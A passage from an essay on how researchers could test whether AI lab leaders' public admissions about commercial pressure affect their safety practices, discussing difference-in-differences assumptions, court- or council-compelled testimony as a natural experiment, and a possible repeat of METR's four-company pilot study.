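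Economists call this method *difference in differences*. It assumes that without the admission, both labs would have changed by the same amount. That is a strong assumption when there are only a handful of frontier labs, each in a different commercial position. If Amodei is right about the race to the top, the silent lab may also have copied the lab that made the admission, and the calculation would then understate the admission's effect.

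Researchers could avoid some of these problems by using dates the companies didn't choose. When a city council or a court compels some labs to testify about commercial pressure and not others, the timing has little to do with what the labs were already planning. Researchers could also compare safeguards within a single lab, to see whether those its leaders had mentioned in public, such as Anthropic's classifiers, survived cost-cutting better than those nobody had mentioned.

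All of this requires comparable records from several companies, which only an evaluator with access to each of them could collect. METR's pilot study is a possible starting point because it covered four companies in the same month, before most of the admissions. If METR repeated the study with the same questions, it could see whether the three companies whose leaders have since spoken about their incentives had changed more than Meta, whose leaders have said little.
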